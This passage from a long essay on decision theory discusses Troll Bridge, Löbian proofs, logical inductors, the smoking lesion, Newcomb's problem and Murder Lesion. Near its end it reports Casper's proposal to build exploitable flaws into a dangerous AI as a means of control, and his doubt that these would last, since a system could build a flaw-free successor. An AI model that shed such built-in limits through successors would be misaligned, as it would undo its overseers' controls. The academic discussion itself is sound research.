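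Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. Since the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, the agent has also proved that if it crosses, PA is inconsistent, and it reasons as though crossing could cause the inconsistency.

Intervening gives a different answer. If something outside the agent sets its output to "cross" and leaves PA as it is, the troll does nothing, because PA is consistent, and the agent gets 10. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent's absurd belief is about the better act.

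### Eisenstat's example without the troll

Eisenstat first used this structure to refute a proposal about counterfactuals. Scott Garrabrant had informally conjectured that we could compare the lengths of proofs to tell what would happen if an agent took an act. Under his proposal, if PA has a much shorter proof of "if the agent takes the act, the result is good" than of "if the agent takes the act, the result is not good", then the result would be good. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* traces the idea, nicknamed the "trolljecture", to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The idea has some appeal in the five-and-ten problem, where it is very easy to prove that a $10 bill pays $10.

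In Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, an agent chooses between two acts. Act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while act 2 yields 5 either way. (Subtracting 5 from each payoff and doubling the result gives the payoffs of Troll Bridge.) The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 yields 10, and act 2 otherwise.

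PA can prove that act 1 would bring 0. In outline, the argument is this:

1. Suppose that the agent takes act 1. Its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that act 1 brings 10.
2. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent takes act 1.
3. Together these give a proof in PA that the agent gets 10.
4. The agent can get 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
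5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, and the agent gets 0.

PA does not prove that act 1 would bring anything other than 0. According to the conjecture, then, the agent really would have received 0 from act 1, and PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat finds both conclusions wrong. He thinks it would be surprising if a good account of counterfactuals were certain of the less plausible result, since even someone unsure whether PA is consistent should give some probability to each.

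The example also works when the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n. The misleading proof is then short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that act 1 brings 10 has to be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken act 1. PA does contain such a long proof, which traces the agent's program to the end and shows that it takes act 2. If n rises from a thousand to a million, its logarithm only doubles, but the shortest proof that act 1 brings 10 must now be more than a million steps long.

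Eisenstat locates the fault in the first step, which he calls "causally backwards". The search causes the act, but in this step we infer from the act that the search succeeded. The inference is logically valid, and a detective would reason the same way. But when we ask what would happen if the agent took act 1, we mean an intervention on the act, which would cut the arrow from the search to the act. Eisenstat says nobody yet has a good equivalent of this operation for logical facts.

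A later version of the conjecture, which used a different measure of distance between statements, also failed because of a counterexample from Eisenstat.

### The parallel with the smoking lesion

The inference from an act back to its cause is also what leads an evidential agent to give up smoking in the smoking-lesion case. Demski compares the two problems point by point:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
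|---|---|---|
| Possible internal defect | A lesion | An inconsistency in the agent's logic |
| Effect of the defect on the act | People with the lesion tend to smoke | An inconsistent agent crosses |
| Harm from the defect | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| Reason for avoiding the act | Smoking is correlated with cancer | PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion |
| Intuitive verdict | The agent should smoke | The agent should not expect an explosion |

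In the last row, the evidential smoker's mistake is choosing the wrong act, whereas the agent at the bridge has a wrong expectation but makes a defensible choice, given its dependence on proofs. Demski acknowledges that some people will not be persuaded by the analogy until they see Troll Bridge defeat an agent that really follows EDT.

He nevertheless thinks proof-based agents are closely related to evidential ones, because both treat actions as if they were observations. An evidential agent adds the act to what it knows and works out how probable each outcome has become, while a proof-based agent adds the act to its axioms and works out what it can now prove. Formally, PA proves C → U = −10 exactly when PA with C as an extra axiom proves U = −10. Both agents revise their beliefs about the act's causes as well as its effects.

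One commenter on *Troll Bridge* argues that the agent's conclusion would be correct for an observer who knew the agent's code. If the observer saw the agent step onto the bridge, they should infer that its logic was inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, so the commenter thinks it should consider only the effects of crossing, and Demski agrees.

Demski now thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he is dissatisfied with the original. Troll Bridge at least does not depend on how a population of smokers behaves, because the agent derives the connection between crossing and inconsistency from its own program.

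The tickle defense doesn't help here either. The agent would have to notice that PA is consistent, rather than notice a craving. If PA is consistent, the agent can't prove that within PA, however much it examines itself.

### Does the result depend on the default action?

The agent stays off the bridge if all its searches fail. Stuart objected that the whole argument depends on this detail. If the agent crossed by default, he reasoned, it could cross without having proved anything good about crossing. Step 3 would then fail, and so would everything after it.

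Changing the default has no effect on the agent described above. PA easily proves that staying off brings 0, so the agent never gets past instruction 4. PA can also prove this, so it still proves that the agent crosses only under instruction 1 or 3. Demski gave essentially this answer when Stuart proposed a more general agent with an adjustable default, and Stuart withdrew the objection.

The default does matter for agents with fewer instructions. Suppose that an agent crosses the bridge unless PA proves that crossing leads to −10. This agent stays off the bridge, even though its rule seems like a sensible way to avoid excessive caution. If PA proves C → U = −10, the agent does not cross, so C is false and C → U = −10 is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves C → U = −10. The argument doesn't depend on the troll, so this agent would also refuse to cross an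 ordinary bridge.

That agent falls for a spurious proof because it has no chicken rule. Casper (2020) writes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that an agent that goes along with any proof about what it will do is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while one willing to defy such proofs is vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski calls this a catch-22, but he does not think agents should drop the chicken rule, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls.

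Demski replied to the objection about defaults that if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, its designers need a way to choose that default in advance, and he doubts there is one. He also suggests changing the troll. If the agent crosses by default, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent reaches its default instruction, as well as whenever PA is inconsistent. The agent would then no longer seem to think that it controls the consistency of PA, but it would still avoid the bridge because it would argue, circularly, that crossing showed it to be irrational. Demski says he has not checked this version of the proof in detail.

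Demski argues that changing the troll to suit the agent is fair because each version tests one decision theory. The troll should punish only reasons for crossing that the theory's supporters would consider bad. Inconsistency is a good thing to punish when the theory relies on proofs, because its supporters can hardly defend acting on a contradiction.

### Is the agent's reasoning sane?

Some readers think the agent has made no mistake. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* restates the agent's reasoning roughly as follows. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. I must therefore have proved that my logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. So the bridge will blow up, and I had better not cross. This is close to Eisenstat's argument about act 1, and the wording makes it sound like ordinary prudence.

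Another commenter adds that the agent is right about itself, since anyone who studies its code can confirm that it crosses only if PA is inconsistent. An agent that acted only when it was certain of its own consistency would never do anything, because that certainty does not exist, but this would not be an error in its reasoning.

Demski accepts the plain-English restatement but doubts that the reasoning is sane, and he explains why with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by moving her queen into danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. She therefore expects to bungle it if she moves the queen, so she plays something else.

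The arithmetic is the same as on the forked path. Suppose that she plays badly on one day in a hundred. In positions like this one, she moves the queen one time in five on a bad day and one time in a thousand on a good day. The probability that she is having a bad day, given that she moves the queen, is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67

If she always completes the checkmate on good days and always bungles it on bad ones, conditioning gives the queen move a 33 per cent chance of success. So she would prefer a quiet move that won half the time. But if she made the queen move whenever the position arose, it would succeed on 99 days in a hundred.

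Demski's principle is that a player must work out a move's consequences before calling it insane. If she assumes from the start that making the move would show her to be insane, her reasoning may be circular, because she may avoid the move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she avoids it.

The first commenter was not convinced, and replied that if a player's skill varies from day to day and her last few moves were poor, she has good reason to expect more mistakes and might as well take them into account in advance. Demski conceded that a move that looks poor on independent grounds can be evidence that worse moves will follow. He still rejects the circular judgment that a move is poor only because the player expects to play badly after making it.

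The commenter also offered a case where similar backward reasoning seems harmless. Suppose that a bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that it would cross only if it had proved the bridge safe, so if it crossed, the bridge would be safe. Demski replied that the agent does not need to reason from its own crossing. A proof that the bridge is safe would make it safe, so Löb's theorem gives a proof of its safety that does not involve the agent's actions.

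Both sides agree that crossing would be good evidence that PA is inconsistent, but they disagree about whether the agent may use that evidence to decide whether to cross. Demski reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory think it makes perfect sense for the agent to regard its act as controlling the consistency of PA. He thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether that attitude is reasonable. I think we should distinguish evidence about PA's consistency from control over it. If PA is consistent, making this agent cross would not have changed that, however reliable crossing is as a sign of inconsistency.

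That leaves open whether the agent's argument is circular in the way the chess player's is. Demski admits that the proof-based agent might have an independent reason for thinking that only a defect could make it cross, since it cannot know that crossing is safe and never knowingly takes risks. An agent that could cross the bridge as a calculated risk would not have this reason, and he considers its case much clearer.

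## Troll Bridge for agents that weigh probabilities and learn

Unlike the proof-based agent, an agent that maximizes expected utility should be able to accept a small chance of an explosion for a good chance of getting across, if it is fairly confident that its logic is consistent. *Troll Bridge* gives a version of the problem for this kind of agent, and the agent still doesn't cross.

As before, C is the sentence "the agent crosses", U is the agent's utility, and □ means "PA proves". The agent's probabilities, written P, respect logic: everything that PA proves has probability 1, and everything that PA refutes has probability 0. The agent follows these instructions in order:

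1. If P(C) = 0, cross.
2. Otherwise, if P(¬C) = 0, stay off.
3. Otherwise, take the act with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking it. If the two are equal, stay off.

The first two instructions are a chicken rule for probabilities, and they cover the cases in which a conditional expectation would be undefined. The third is EDT. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses under instruction 1, an instruction that doesn't depend on whether crossing is a good idea. The payoffs are still 10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying off. If PA is consistent, the agent never uses instruction 1, so the bridge is safe.

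### Why the agent is certain of an explosion

The argument follows the same path as the logical one, and everything up to step 6 again takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves C → U = −10.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses. It did so either under instruction 1 or under instruction 3, because crossing had the higher expected utility.
3. Instruction 3 applies only if P(C) is above zero. By step 1, P(C and U ≠ −10) = 0, so P(U = −10 | C) = P(C) / P(C) = 1. Crossing therefore has an expected utility of −10. PA also proves that staying off brings 0, so under instruction 3 the agent would have stayed off.
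4. So the agent crossed under instruction 1, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. Dropping the assumption that the agent crosses leaves C → U = −10.
6. Dropping the assumption in step 1 leaves □(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10).
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C → U = −10.

The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it values crossing at −10 and stays off.

An ordinary gambler who thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an explosion would cross, because crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8 to her. She would cross at any chance below 50 per cent. If she would lose only 0.000001 units in an explosion, she would cross even if she were 99.9999 per cent sure of one, since crossing would still be worth about 0.000009. The agent stays off in both cases, because the proof requires only that an explosion be worse than staying off. Casper makes the same point with a prior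 chance of explosion of 0.0001, a loss of 0.0001 if it happens, and a gain of 1 for getting across.

The agent can be almost certain that nothing is wrong with it. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to crossing under instruction 1. It is certain that it won't cross for any other reason, so its total probability of crossing is also one in a million. Conditional on crossing, its probability of an explosion is therefore 1. This has the same structure as the forked path with q = 0, where no healthy hiker goes right, so anyone who does must have the lesion.

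But the hikers could have avoided that trap, because when enough healthy hikers went right at the start, conditioning encouraged the rest to follow. Eve would also have taken the $100 if she had expected to. At the bridge, Löb's theorem rules out the habit of crossing, whatever the agent initially believes about its own consistency. This makes the probabilistic version a stronger objection to EDT than either of those cases. Demski says that he has defended EDT against criticisms like the one in his chess example, but that those defenses don't work here.

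The rule for ties makes little difference. If the agent crossed whenever its two options were equally good, a tie would be another possible reason for crossing in step 2. Demski then has the troll also blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of a tie, and the proof still works. This change is only a precaution, because under the assumption in step 1 the two acts are worth −10 and 0, so they can't tie.

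### Agents that have not seen every proof

No real agent knows everything that follows from its axioms. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that a more realistic agent might have a hunch that crossing was 99 per cent likely to be safe, and could cross for that reason without being inconsistent. Demski replied that an agent that is uncertain about logic still accepts proofs, so it would give up its hunch once it found the argument above. He claims that the argument works for any agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

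A later comment raised a more technical difficulty about the meaning of □. If □ means "PA proves", an agent with limited resources might cross because it hasn't found the proof yet, so step 3 fails. If □ means "the agent's own search finds a proof", step 3 works, but a finite search proves far less than PA does, and Löb's theorem may not apply to it. Demski answered that, given some further assumptions, a bounded search can still establish a form of the theorem about itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) provides a version for systems with limited memory and processing speed. Demski concedes that a bounded search is not, in general, guaranteed to find the right proof.

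### Letting the agent explore

Since the bridge is safe, we might make the agent cross at random now and then, so that it can find this out. But the troll punishes crossing for any reason other than its being a good idea, and random exploration is such a reason. Demski defends this extension of the troll's rule by linking exploration to the chicken rule through a chain of similar rules:

- If the agent proves that it will not take an act, it takes it.
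- If the agent gives an act probability 0, it takes it.
- If the agent gives an act a probability below some small ε, it takes it.
- With probability ε, the agent takes the act at random.

The rule about proofs and the rule about zero probability coincide if the agent's probabilities are consistent with logic and are above zero for everything PA doesn't refute. Raising the threshold from zero to ε also covers acts so improbable that the agent has hardly any experience of them. Random exploration has much the same effect, but the unpredictability comes from an outside source instead of the agent's own probabilities.

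Demski's exploring agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In a small fraction of rounds it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the chicken rule and then EDT. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent.

Suppose the agent explores in 1 per cent of rounds. If it habitually crosses, then in 1,000 rounds it makes 990 ordinary crossings, worth 10 units each, and 5 exploratory ones, worth −10 each, so its crossings average about 9.9. If it habitually stays off, it crosses only 5 times and gets −10 each time. Either habit therefore looks right to an agent that has it, although crossing earns 9,850 units in total and staying off loses 50.

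The agent again loses the good habit because of Löb's theorem. Suppose that PA proves that crossing brings −10 in some particular round, and that the agent crosses in that round. The agent already knew that crossing would bring −10 and not crossing would bring 0, so it can't have crossed to maximize its expected utility. It must have been exploring or following the chicken rule, and in both cases the bridge blows up. So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing brings −10.

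### A logical inductor that changes its mind

This agent still knows every logical truth that PA can prove, whereas a logical inductor's probabilities come to reflect proofs only over time. Demski claims that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 in nearly every round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. Demski calls the argument for this claim a little more complicated than the others, and *Troll Bridge* omits it.

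Demski had sketched a similar argument earlier, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), for an agent that chooses a policy using an early stage of its inductor and then applies it to the beliefs of a later stage. Suppose that by the early stage the inductor has proved that crossing in some round will lead to an explosion, and that the agent crosses in that round. If the round is late enough, the inductor's probabilities agree closely with its proofs, so the agent's policy would have been not to cross. The agent must therefore have crossed because it was exploring, so the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that crossing leads to an explosion in every sufficiently late round. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays this result. Demski says he has not checked the sketch in detail.

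Paul Christiano doubted this in a comment, warning that the phrase "sufficiently late" needs great care. He proposed a test case in which a trader designed to get the agent to cross starts with 90 per cent of the money in the inductor's market. Demski replied that this trader would lose its influence immediately in one version of logical induction, where a sentence's probability jumps to 1 as soon as a proof appears. He conceded that the proof might fail for an inductor in which the probabilities of proved sentences rise quickly but not immediately.

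*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) agrees with Christiano's test that the version with the sudden jump probably fails, and it finds a way for the standard version to fail too. A trader in the standard market can bet without limit on a sentence that has a proof, because the bet can't lose. If a proof appeared that crossing was bad, even a trader with little money could bet enough on it to overwhelm the trader that favored crossing. The agent would then believe the proof and not cross, as the Löbian argument requires.

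The post's remedy is to limit how many shares any trader can buy or sell at once. In its version, a safe crossing is worth 1, staying off the bridge 0.5 and an explosion 0, so the agent crosses as long as the market values crossing above 0.5. A wealthy trader, the enforcer, starts buying shares in a safe crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and will spend all its money to keep the price from falling below 50.5 cents. Because the other traders' bets are limited, a proof that crossing was bad would not let them immediately overcome the enforcer's buying. The step from "there is a proof that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad" then fails, so the misleading proof never appears and the agent keeps crossing.

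This result depends on an unproved conjecture that a gambler who keeps making losing bets against a much richer opponent will probably never become as rich as the opponent. It also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market faster than news of safe crossings. The modified algorithm is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders could exploit its slow response to proofs, but the post claims that it keeps all the good properties proved for the original. The post calls the solution "horribly hacky". Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that every learner with roughly the powers of a logical inductor must eventually stop crossing.

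### Believing proofs less firmly, or not looking for them

The modified market works because a proof no longer immediately determines what the agent believes. Similarly, a comment on *Musings on Exploration* notes that Löb's theorem fails if we replace "provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95". The usual proof of the theorem relies on ψ being provable whenever φ and φ → ψ are. But if φ and φ → ψ each have a probability of 0.95, ψ is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.90.

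In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski finds this kind of looseness interesting but unprincipled. Others can make a risk-free profit by betting against an agent that is slow to accept proofs, so the agent has good reason to follow logic more closely. But if it does, it can no longer cross the bridge. He knows of no principle about belief that would justify staying loose in this one case, other than that it helps.

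Another commenter on *Troll Bridge* proposed that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the proof. It could reason that it is generally sensible, conclude that it will probably be fine, and cross. Demski objected that the agent would have to know in advance which thoughts to avoid, which is a hard problem. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when a learning algorithm's beliefs are usually poor. And if the agent wrongly decided that a useful line of thought was harmful, it would have no way to discover its mistake.

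The commenter also suggested letting the agent erase the proof after finding it and return to its earlier beliefs. Demski answered with a case in which a powerful being rewards one act and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realized the scheme exists. An agent that realizes this and then erases the thought no longer knows which act to take, and is punished for guessing wrong.

### When a troll punishes a reinforcement learner

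A typical reinforcement learner explores but does no logical reasoning. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses in order to explore, it may never learn to cross, because every attempt ends in an explosion. Demski does not count this as a true case of Troll Bridge. A learner that starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing will cross and keep getting good results, like the agent above that averaged 9.9.

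*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* turns this into two tests for a true instance. First, the example must make crossing impossible whatever the agent believes at the start. If an agent stayed off only because it thought PA was probably inconsistent, its choice would not seem strange. Second, even when failure is total, the agent must still seem to have a way out that it could simply take.

Demski then makes the troll harsher, so that it also punishes any learner that crosses without a record of successful crossings. Every learner's first crossing is therefore punished, so no learner can build up that record, and avoiding the bridge is sensible.

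| Agent and troll | Is crossing impossible whatever the agent believes at the start? | Does the agent seem to have a way out? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner, troll punishes exploration | No | Yes, if it starts optimistic |
| Reinforcement learner, troll also punishes crossing without a good record | Yes | No |
| Probabilistic agent, troll punishes the chicken rule | Yes | Yes, it could simply cross |

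Only the probabilistic agent's case passes both tests. If PA is consistent, the troll would let the agent cross, and the agent doesn't cross only because of its own proof.

### Is the problem fair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the exploring version is unfair because someone could design a similar troll for almost any method of learning about untried acts. If a method sometimes acts at random, the troll punishes those acts. Other methods add a bonus to each act for the information it would bring, and a troll can punish crossing whenever that bonus is large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll struck whenever she thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

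The post makes an exception for Thompson sampling because it has no separate exploration step for a troll to target. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true. A commenter replied that the method still randomizes, and the author conceded that a troll could punish any crossing that wasn't the agent's top-ranked act.

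The post compares exploration to a randomized trial, one of the best ways to learn what causes what. It argues that we shouldn't expect an agent to do well in an environment that sabotages that ability. This is a good objection to using the exploring version as evidence against exploration. It is weaker against the probabilistic version, in which a consistent agent never explores and the troll never has anything to punish.

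A commenter on *Troll Bridge* raised a different worry about fairness. They proposed a troll that blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses despite being able to prove that crossing brings −10. Almost any agent that expects more than −10 from staying off would then fail, whatever its theory of counterfactuals. Demski replied that this troll begs the question because it punishes agents for not treating provable consequences as the right guide to action, a principle he thinks Troll Bridge calls into doubt. The original trolls avoid this fault if evidentialists agree that the chicken rule alone is a bad reason to act.

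### Would it matter in practice?

Demski says that situations of this kind are not high on his list of concerns. He suggests that cases relevant to existential risk might involve alien superintelligences trolling a human-built AI. He uses outlandish examples because it is hard to work out what a theory of counterfactuals implies in a complicated real situation. He also takes seriously the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that we should accept that agents will be vulnerable to it.

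Casper looks at the problem from an attacker's side. He defines an Achilles heel as a lasting flaw that designers could build or train into a system, and that causes failures in rare situations but little harm in ordinary ones. He hypothesizes that even a superintelligent system could have such flaws. Troll Bridge fits the rarity condition well because the agent must meet a troll that can read its source code. Casper suggests that people might use the flaw to keep a dangerous system from taking certain actions, and that the most promising way to introduce it might be to teach the system to reason in the vulnerable way.

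But he doubts that the flaw would last, because a system could build a successor without it. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thinks it somewhat plausible that an agent could start with the chicken rule and use it to work out that it should not follow the rule in cases like Troll Bridge. Neither of them gives a worked-out design.

Some later work on successors gives reason for optimism about a related problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents will preserve their own properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle in earlier research, which studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard. Stuart Armstrong observed that this obstacle does not apply to probabilistic agents, and *Understanding Trust* sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough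 in Troll Bridge, however, because the probabilistic agent is still certain of everything it can prove.

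## Cases in which conditioning gives the better answer

Agents that condition on their acts do worse than they could at the bridge and on the forked path, but agents that intervene do badly in other problems, mainly when somebody has predicted the act or when the act is evidence about its own effects.

### Why the one-boxers are rich

The best-known complaint against causal decision theory is that its followers end up poor in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of one-boxing ask them, "Why ain'cha rich?" Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two agents who face the boxes once a month, each time believing it is the only time. Eva takes only the opaque box, and Casey takes both. In almost every month, Eva makes $1,000,000 and Casey makes $1,000. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey $101,000.

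An evidentialist can't assume that the rational act is the one with the highest average return, because these averages come from conditioning on the act, and causal theorists reject that method. Wells therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation. EDT's followers get richer than CDT's, and supposedly the best explanation is that EDT gives better advice.

Causal theorists reply that Eva had better opportunities. In Wells's illustration, an observer looks at each agent's eyes the day before and puts the million in the opaque box if they are blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box and makes $1,000,000 a month, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and makes $1,000. Blue is richer because of the observer's policy, and forgoes $1,000 every month by not taking the other box. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might use a brain scan and reward everyone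 whose brain has a certain property. Eva's brain has it and Casey's does not, so only Eva's opaque box contains the million.

According to Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the principle behind two-boxing is that you should not choose an act when you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. Schwarz thinks two-boxing is rational even though almost all one-boxers leave with a million.

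The comparison with eye color is imperfect in two ways. Blue already knows the color of Blue's eyes, so taking one box gives Blue no further evidence about what the box contains, and EDT therefore recommends taking both, as Wells notes. Also, nobody gets blue eyes by adopting a new decision theory, whereas an agent who became a committed one-boxer before the scan could expect a full box. Causal theorists agree that this is a good reason to become a one-boxer before the scan, but they deny that it is a reason to decline the extra $1,000 afterwards.

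Wells also describes a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and the evidentialists end up poorer. A box contains either a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. An agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor, which we can assume is perfect, forecasts her choice and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and she will take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and she will pay. Otherwise, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or she can spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

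If the light is on and she pays, the box must contain the check, because with an invoice the light would have been off. The same sort of reasoning gives the other conditional values:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Takes it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If an evidential agent looks, she will therefore pay for the box whatever the light shows and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free and averages −$1,000. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free and averages $1,000.

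The coin affects every agent in the same way, so the evidential agent can't blame her losses on a lack of opportunity. She could avoid these losses by choosing a policy before she looks, as in Evidential Blackmail, but not by choosing one act at a time. Either theory seems able to make its followers poorer, depending on the problem.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with no predictor at all. Two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each knows that the other is identical. The payoffs to either program are:

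| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Program defects | 3 | 1 |

A causal agent assigns a fixed probability p to its copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. If the agent conditions on its act, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so both programs cooperate and each get 2.

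Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is the right choice. Neither program influences the other, but it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects. They add that the match need not be perfect. If the other player acts the same way with probability 0.9, conditioning gives an expected payoff of 1.8 for cooperation and 1.2 for defection, and cooperation comes out higher at any probability above 0.75. They suggest that an artificial agent might face a dilemma like this with its own programmers, who know it well enough to predict it.

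They grant that CDT correctly answers a related question. If somebody could rewrite one program after the copying, the best change would be to make it defect, because the other program would stay the same. But when a program is only deciding what to do, its copy makes the same decision.

Many decision theorists still favor defection because it pays better whatever the copy does. This reasoning can lose money in a game from Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. Two people each decide whether to open a box, and a fair coin toss determines the payoffs. On heads, anyone who opens the box gains $60. On tails, both people lose $40 for each person who opens it. Opening raises a causal agent's expected payoff by $10 whatever the other person does, so a causal agent and her clone both open the box. Each then gains $60 on heads or loses $80 on tails, an expected loss of $10.

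Beforehand, each can buy a bet that costs $65 and pays $140 on tails, which looks like a good deal. With the bet, each loses exactly $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A pair of evidential clones would buy the bet and leave the box shut, and each would gain $5 on average. Schwarz is still convinced that CDT is right. A causal theorist can say that each causal player had the bad luck to meet someone who opens the box.

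*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) offers a different diagnosis. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Here the bets are offered to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. On waking, "thirders" give heads a probability of one third, and "halfers" give it one half. The paper constructs a Dutch book against causal thirders, and Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against causal halfers in 2004, so a causal agent loses on either view. (A Dutch book from 2010 works against evidential thirders, so only evidential halfers escape all three.) The paper attributes the causal agent's loss to CDT, which lets outcomes that she knows to be impossible influence her choice. In the copy's dilemma, the agent likewise knows that outcomes in which the two programs act differently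 are impossible.

### Murder Lesion

In the cases so far, the causal agent's act was evidence about her circumstances, but she knew which act was better whatever those circumstances were. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which the better act depends on the circumstances. Joyce (2009) works through one of them, Murder Lesion, in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*.

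An assassin has a gun aimed at King Alfred. If she kills him, his brother will take the throne and bring in a golden age, worth 10 to her. If she shoots and misses, Alfred will have her tortured, worth −10. Not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they miss if they shoot, and 70 per cent of people with the lesion shoot. People without it never miss, but only 10 per cent of them shoot. The assassin does not know whether she has the lesion.

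Out of 100 people in her position, 30 have the lesion, and 21 of those shoot. The other 70 are healthy, and 7 of those shoot. Three quarters of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion:

P(lesion | shoots) = 21 / 28 = 0.75

shooting, by intervening = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4

shooting, by conditioning = 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 10 = −5

Intervening favors shooting, while conditioning favors holding her fire. Egan claims that CDT tells her to shoot and that only refraining is rational.

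On the forked path, the lesion made a hiker worse off by the same amount on either branch, so learning about it didn't help in choosing between them. The assassin's lesion determines whether her shot will hit, so even a causal theorist would tell her to hold her fire if she learned that she had it. This makes the evidence from her own act much harder to dismiss.

Still, the argument for refraining has the same weakness as the argument for going left on the forked path, because shooting is a bad sign only while healthy people rarely shoot. If more than 30 per cent of healthy people shot, fewer than half of the shooters would have the lesion, and conditioning would also favor shooting. If all 100 people shot, they would average 4, the value that intervening gives, but they would get 0 if they all refrained.

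### Joyce's reply

Joyce rejects both of Egan's claims. He holds that an agent following CDT should evaluate her acts by her present beliefs but need not act on that evaluation at once. She should act on it only if her beliefs reflect all her available evidence about what her acts would cause and let her be confident that she will do whatever has the highest expected utility.

The assassin fails both conditions at the start. She values shooting at 4 but gives herself only a 28 per cent chance of doing it. Once she notices that she prefers to shoot, she should think it more likely that she will. Being more likely to shoot is evidence that she has the nerve, and so the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. If the probability of the lesion rises above one half, she starts to prefer refraining. This new preference suggests that she lacks the nerve and is probably healthy, so shooting looks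 better again.

Her deliberation can settle only when the probability of the lesion is exactly one half and both acts are worth 0. How likely she then is to shoot depends on which of her beliefs stay fixed while she deliberates:

| Fixed beliefs | Final probability of shooting | P(lesion given shooting) |
|---|---|---|
| What each act indicates about the lesion | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| How the lesion affects behavior | 0.4 | 0.875 |

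Joyce leans towards keeping the lesion's effects on behavior fixed, because this treats the assassin's act as partly an effect of the lesion. He admits he has no principled argument against the alternative.

Tossing a coin would not give her a stable choice. If the toss is independent of the lesion, deciding to toss gives her no evidence about whether she has the lesion, so she would still prefer to shoot outright.

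The reply shows that a causal agent need not rush to shoot, but it doesn't support Egan's verdict, because Joyce allows her either to shoot or to refrain once her deliberation has settled. The shot is also still worth more by intervening, which now gives 0, than by conditioning, which gives −5 or −7.5 depending on which row of the table applies. Her own beliefs imply that she will probably miss if she shoots.

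### Two boxes for a dollar each

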